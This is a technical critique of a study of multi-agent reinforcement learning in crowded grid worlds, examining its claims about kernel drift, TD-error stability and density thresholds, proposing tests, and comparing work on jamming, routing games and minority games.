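Yamaguchi's rule for ending episodes may have further lowered the scores of larger groups. An episode stops as soon as the total reward reaches $0.8N$. With 18 agents on the grid of side 24, the target is 14.4. If all of them walk straight to the goal, which takes about 16 steps on average, the episode ends after roughly 16 arrivals and counts as a failure, although the last two agents were on their way. Such early stops are possible in every condition except the two with the fewest agents, because groups of 2 or 4 cannot reach the target until everyone has arrived. Those two conditions lie in the region where success was highest.

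It is unclear whether this affected the published success rates. Yamaguchi includes the rule in the description of the environment and mentions no exception for evaluation. If the rates came from the last quarter of training, the rule did apply. The smooth rise in co-reach with 16 agents suggests either that the rule had little effect there or that co-reach does not require every agent to arrive.

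The contrast between smooth learning and repeated collapse is harder to explain by group size, because the two groups were similar in size, with 16 and 18 agents. It also counts against crowding as the cause, since the fluctuating group had half the density of the stable one. The larger grid probably made the goal harder to find. Within the time limit, an agent can visit every cell of the smallest grid, but at most about half of the cells when the grid is 16 cells wide, a third at 24 and a quarter at 32. Yamaguchi also mentions the effort of exploration as one reason larger grids are harder.

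### Why the map has two boundaries

Two contour lines at a phase distance of about 0.4, which Yamaguchi calls a double instability ridge, separate the three regimes. But the distance is zero at a point in the middle of the range and grows in both directions from it, so any series of conditions that runs from good results to bad ones and passes close to this point must cross the 0.4 level twice.

Suppose the reference values are both 0.5, and that success and stability fall together at a constant rate from 1 to 0, with no jump anywhere:

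| Success rate and stability index | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase distance | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The distance crosses the 0.4 threshold when both measures are 0.78 and again when they are 0.22. A map of these conditions would show two contour lines with a "fragile" region between them, even though the decline is gradual. With a threshold of 0.3, the lines would be at 0.71 and 0.29.

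The reference point also depends on which conditions the experiment includes. Unless there are ties, 8 of the 19 conditions lie above the 60th percentile however good or bad the results are. Adding more crowded grids would lower the reference point and could move a condition from one regime to another without any change in its agents.

Evidence for a phase transition has to come from the success rate or another direct measurement. That measurement should change more steeply with density as the system grows, and detecting this would require closely spaced densities. Here each density is twice the one before, so the data can locate a threshold only to within a factor of two.

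### What TD-error variance can reveal

TD errors vary for reasons other than kernel drift. An agent that rarely reaches the goal receives $-0.005$ at almost every step and learns to predict it, so its TD errors are small. Suppose that an unexpected arrival produces a TD error of 1 and all other steps produce an error of 0. The variance is then 0.048 if one step in 20 is an arrival, but 0.001 if one in 1,000 is. If 0.048 is the largest variance in any condition, agents that arrive once in 1,000 steps have a stability index of 0.98. A high index could therefore mean that agents predict their rewards well or that they rarely reach the goal.

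The paper is inconsistent about where TD-error variance is high. The main text reports that the variance rises with density and that stability falls steadily as the grid grows. Appendix A.3 reports that the variance depends mainly on grid size and is larger on the two small grids. On the two large grids it is small and often nearly flat, especially in the jammed conditions. By the formula for $S$, those conditions should count as highly stable, but the main text reports a low index for them.

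The location of the ridge is equally uncertain. The main text associates it with low stability, but appendix A.2 uses a peak in the stability index to locate it at a density of 0.06 to 0.08 on the grid of side 24. The variance is lowest at that peak.

The shared replay buffer, which holds 100,000 transitions, may also cause differences between conditions. If every agent stores every step, a full episode produces 128 transitions with 2 agents on the smallest grid and 55,296 with 288 agents on the grid of side 24. The buffer then covers more than 780 episodes for the small group and fewer than two for the large one. The small group therefore learns from much older experience, which could affect its TD errors even if its policies changed as fast as the large group's.

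TD errors also contribute to gradient noise, because the gradient for one transition is the TD error, limited to between $-1$ and 1, times the sensitivity of the value estimate to the network's weights. Gradient noise is therefore not a separate cause that takes over when drift fades. Yamaguchi notes that the gradient measure also reflects the shape of the loss function and the optimiser's momentum. The training procedure scales down any gradient larger than 1, so the late growth in variance was presumably measured before this scaling and need not mean that the policies changed much.

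### Identical agents can face a changing kernel

To test whether differences between agents cause the drift, Yamaguchi removed the identifiers. This experiment used 25 seeds and only the grids of side 8 and 16. TD-error variance stayed low, the success rate no longer depended on density, and the three regimes disappeared. Yamaguchi concludes that removing identifiers "eliminates drift entirely" and that small differences between agents are necessary for drift.

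According to the argument, agents without identifiers share the same policy and therefore the same kernel, but that kernel can still change over time. In the door game, a robot's chance of getting the table through on the left fell from 0.72 to 0.27 when its partner went left less often. If the two robots share a network without identifiers, both start going left less often at the same time, so their kernels change but remain equal.

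The appendix's conclusion depends on a changed definition of drift. In the main text, drift is the change in one agent's kernel during training, while in the appendix it is the difference between an agent's kernel and a common one. Removing identifiers may eliminate differences between agents, but the common kernel still changes whenever the shared policy does.

The success rate may also have stayed flat because it was already near its minimum and could not fall much further as density rose. According to the paper, no coordinated regime remained at any density, which would include the condition with two agents on the smallest grid. It is also odd that two agents heading for the same goal should need identifiers, since they do not need separate roles. Yamaguchi does not describe what the agents observe. If each receives a list of all agents' positions, for example, the identifier may be the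 only way to tell which position is its own. Removing it would then make navigation harder for reasons unrelated to drift.

The reported effect on gradients is also inconsistent. According to the discussion, gradient variance remained low and flat without identifiers. According to the appendix, gradients were several times larger than before, and their variance rose steeply and then slowly declined.

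### Separating drift from crowding

The study establishes that, under this training method, whole groups succeeded less often on larger and more crowded grids. Identifiers also affected agents that shared a network, and learning was less steady with 18 agents on the grid of side 24 than with 16 on a smaller one. The study leaves open whether kernel drift caused any of this and whether sharp transitions exist.

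The existing runs could help separate density from group size. Three conditions have 32 agents: a grid of side 8 at a density of 0.5, one of side 16 at 0.125 and one of side 32 at 0.03125. Comparing the share of agents that arrive in each would hold group size constant, although the distance to the goal would still differ. Evaluation episodes should run until every agent has arrived or the time limit is reached.

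A more decisive test would freeze all agents except one after training, and train that one again with its own network. Its partners would no longer change, so its kernel would stay constant. If it still failed to reach the goal about as often as before, ongoing drift would not be needed to explain the failure. Giving every agent its own network and buffer from the start would show whether the results extend to independent learners.

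Kernel drift can also be measured directly. For a chosen state $s$ and action $a_i$, the change in agent $i$'s kernel between training times $t$ and $t+k$ is

$$D_i=\frac12\sum_{s'}\big|P_i^{t+k}(s'\mid s,a_i)-P_i^{t}(s'\mid s,a_i)\big|.$$

For the robots, $D_i$ is 0.45 for going left. In the grid world, an experimenter could place the agents in the same test states at both times, run the other agents' policies from each time, and compare where agent $i$ ends up. Averaging $D_i$ over many states and actions would measure drift without depending on rewards or on the accuracy of the value estimates. Comparing two agents at a single time would separately measure the differences between them.

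### Density thresholds in other systems

Agents can jam even when they do not learn. In *A 2-Dimensional Cellular Automaton for Agents Moving from Origins to Destinations*, agents follow fixed rules on a square lattice. Their average speed drops suddenly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 at a critical density, which is lower on larger lattices. A density threshold can therefore depend on grid size without kernel drift.

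The goal could create such a threshold in Yamaguchi's task. If only one agent can enter the goal per step, at most $8L$ agents can arrive before time runs out, so complete success is impossible above a density of $8/L$. This limit is 0.5 for a side of 16, 0.33 for 24 and 0.25 for 32. With 288 agents on the grid of side 24, even perfect policies would fail, because at most 192 agents could arrive in time. The limit does not apply if many agents can enter at once.

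Randomness can break up jams. In *Noise-enabled goal attainment in crowded collectives*, Liu, Werfel and colleagues (2025) simulated robots that head for random destinations and stop whenever another robot is close in front of them. Below a critical level of noise in their direction of travel, large jams persisted and almost no robot reached its destination. Above that level the jams dissolved, but more noise also made the routes longer, so the robots reached the most destinations just above it. Experiments with physical robots supported the simulations. *Self-propulsion and self-navigation (2021)* likewise reports that the best way to reach individual targets changes abruptly at the jamming density, where less direct routes become useful.

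Yamaguchi's agents have no such noise in evaluation if they always take the action they rate highest. If blocked agents stay in place and their observations do not change, they repeat the same actions until time runs out. Retesting the trained policies with a little exploration would show how many failures come from this repetition.

The closest match among learning agents is Komatsu (2023), *Multi-agent reinforcement learning using echo-state network and its application to pedestrian dynamics*, which trained two groups to walk in opposite directions along a corridor 8 cells wide and 20 long, with its ends joined. An agent earned 1 for each step forward and lost 1 for each step back. A move succeeded only if the target cell was empty and no other agent tried to enter it. The groups formed lanes in all eight trials with 48 agents (a density of 0.3), but ran into each other and came to a standstill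 with 64 (a density of 0.4). The standstill appears as a sudden drop in average speed, a measure that does not require every agent to succeed.

The outcome also depended on the learning method. Agents that learned without pooling their experience also failed with 64 agents. But lanes formed in some trials when both groups shared a network that received each agent's direction as an input, and in some with PPO at a high learning rate. Other deep-learning methods already failed in some trials with 48 agents. Komatsu suggests that agents that make more mistakes may loosen blockages, much as noise does for robots. In a different task, where agents chose between a narrow road and a wide detour, speed fell gradually as density rose. Komatsu thinks larger simulations are needed before the standstill in the corridor can be called a jamming transition.

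Learning itself can also produce a threshold. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study drivers who use multiplicative weights to choose between two roads. They prove that for any fixed learning rate $\epsilon$, traffic no longer settles once total demand $N$ is high enough. If a share $b$ of drivers takes one of the roads at equilibrium, and the costs per unit of traffic on the two roads add up to 1, their update rule makes the equilibrium unstable when

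$$N\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}>\frac{2}{b(1-b)}.$$

With half the drivers on each road and a learning rate of $\epsilon=0.01$, the threshold demand is about 800. Halving the learning rate roughly doubles it. Drivers who stopped learning would not oscillate at any demand, so the instability here comes from simultaneous adaptation. But it depends on demand and learning rate together, and the model has no spatial density.

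Minority games, in which an odd number of agents repeatedly choose between two options and the minority wins, have no spatial density either. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm (2026)*, Q-learners that know how many agents chose each option in the last round coordinate best at a moderate exploration rate $T$, provided they give enough weight to past experience and future rewards. At low $T$ they get stuck in partly coordinated states, and at high $T$ they use resources less efficiently than agents that toss coins. *Optimal coordination of resources (2023)* plots the size of the fluctuations against $T$. The review also describes an abrupt transition as the share of Q-learners changes in a population where the other agents choose among fixed strategies.

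These games bear on the claim that agents must differ to coordinate. In the best-coordinated state of the Q-learners, most agents settle on one option while a single agent keeps switching, which benefits every agent except itself. Agents that adjust their action probabilities directly can also coordinate while each behaves almost at random. Their choices weakly offset one another, which keeps the group's fluctuations small without any lasting division into roles.

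Density alone may also be a poor predictor of difficulty in spatial tasks. *Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Ren, Ewing and colleagues, 2025) examines how long central planning algorithms take to find collision-free paths. Problems with the same map and number of agents can take very different times to solve, and poorly connected maps tend to be harder. Ren and colleagues write that no one has formally studied phase transitions in this field, and that it is very hard to find a single number that predicts a problem's difficulty.
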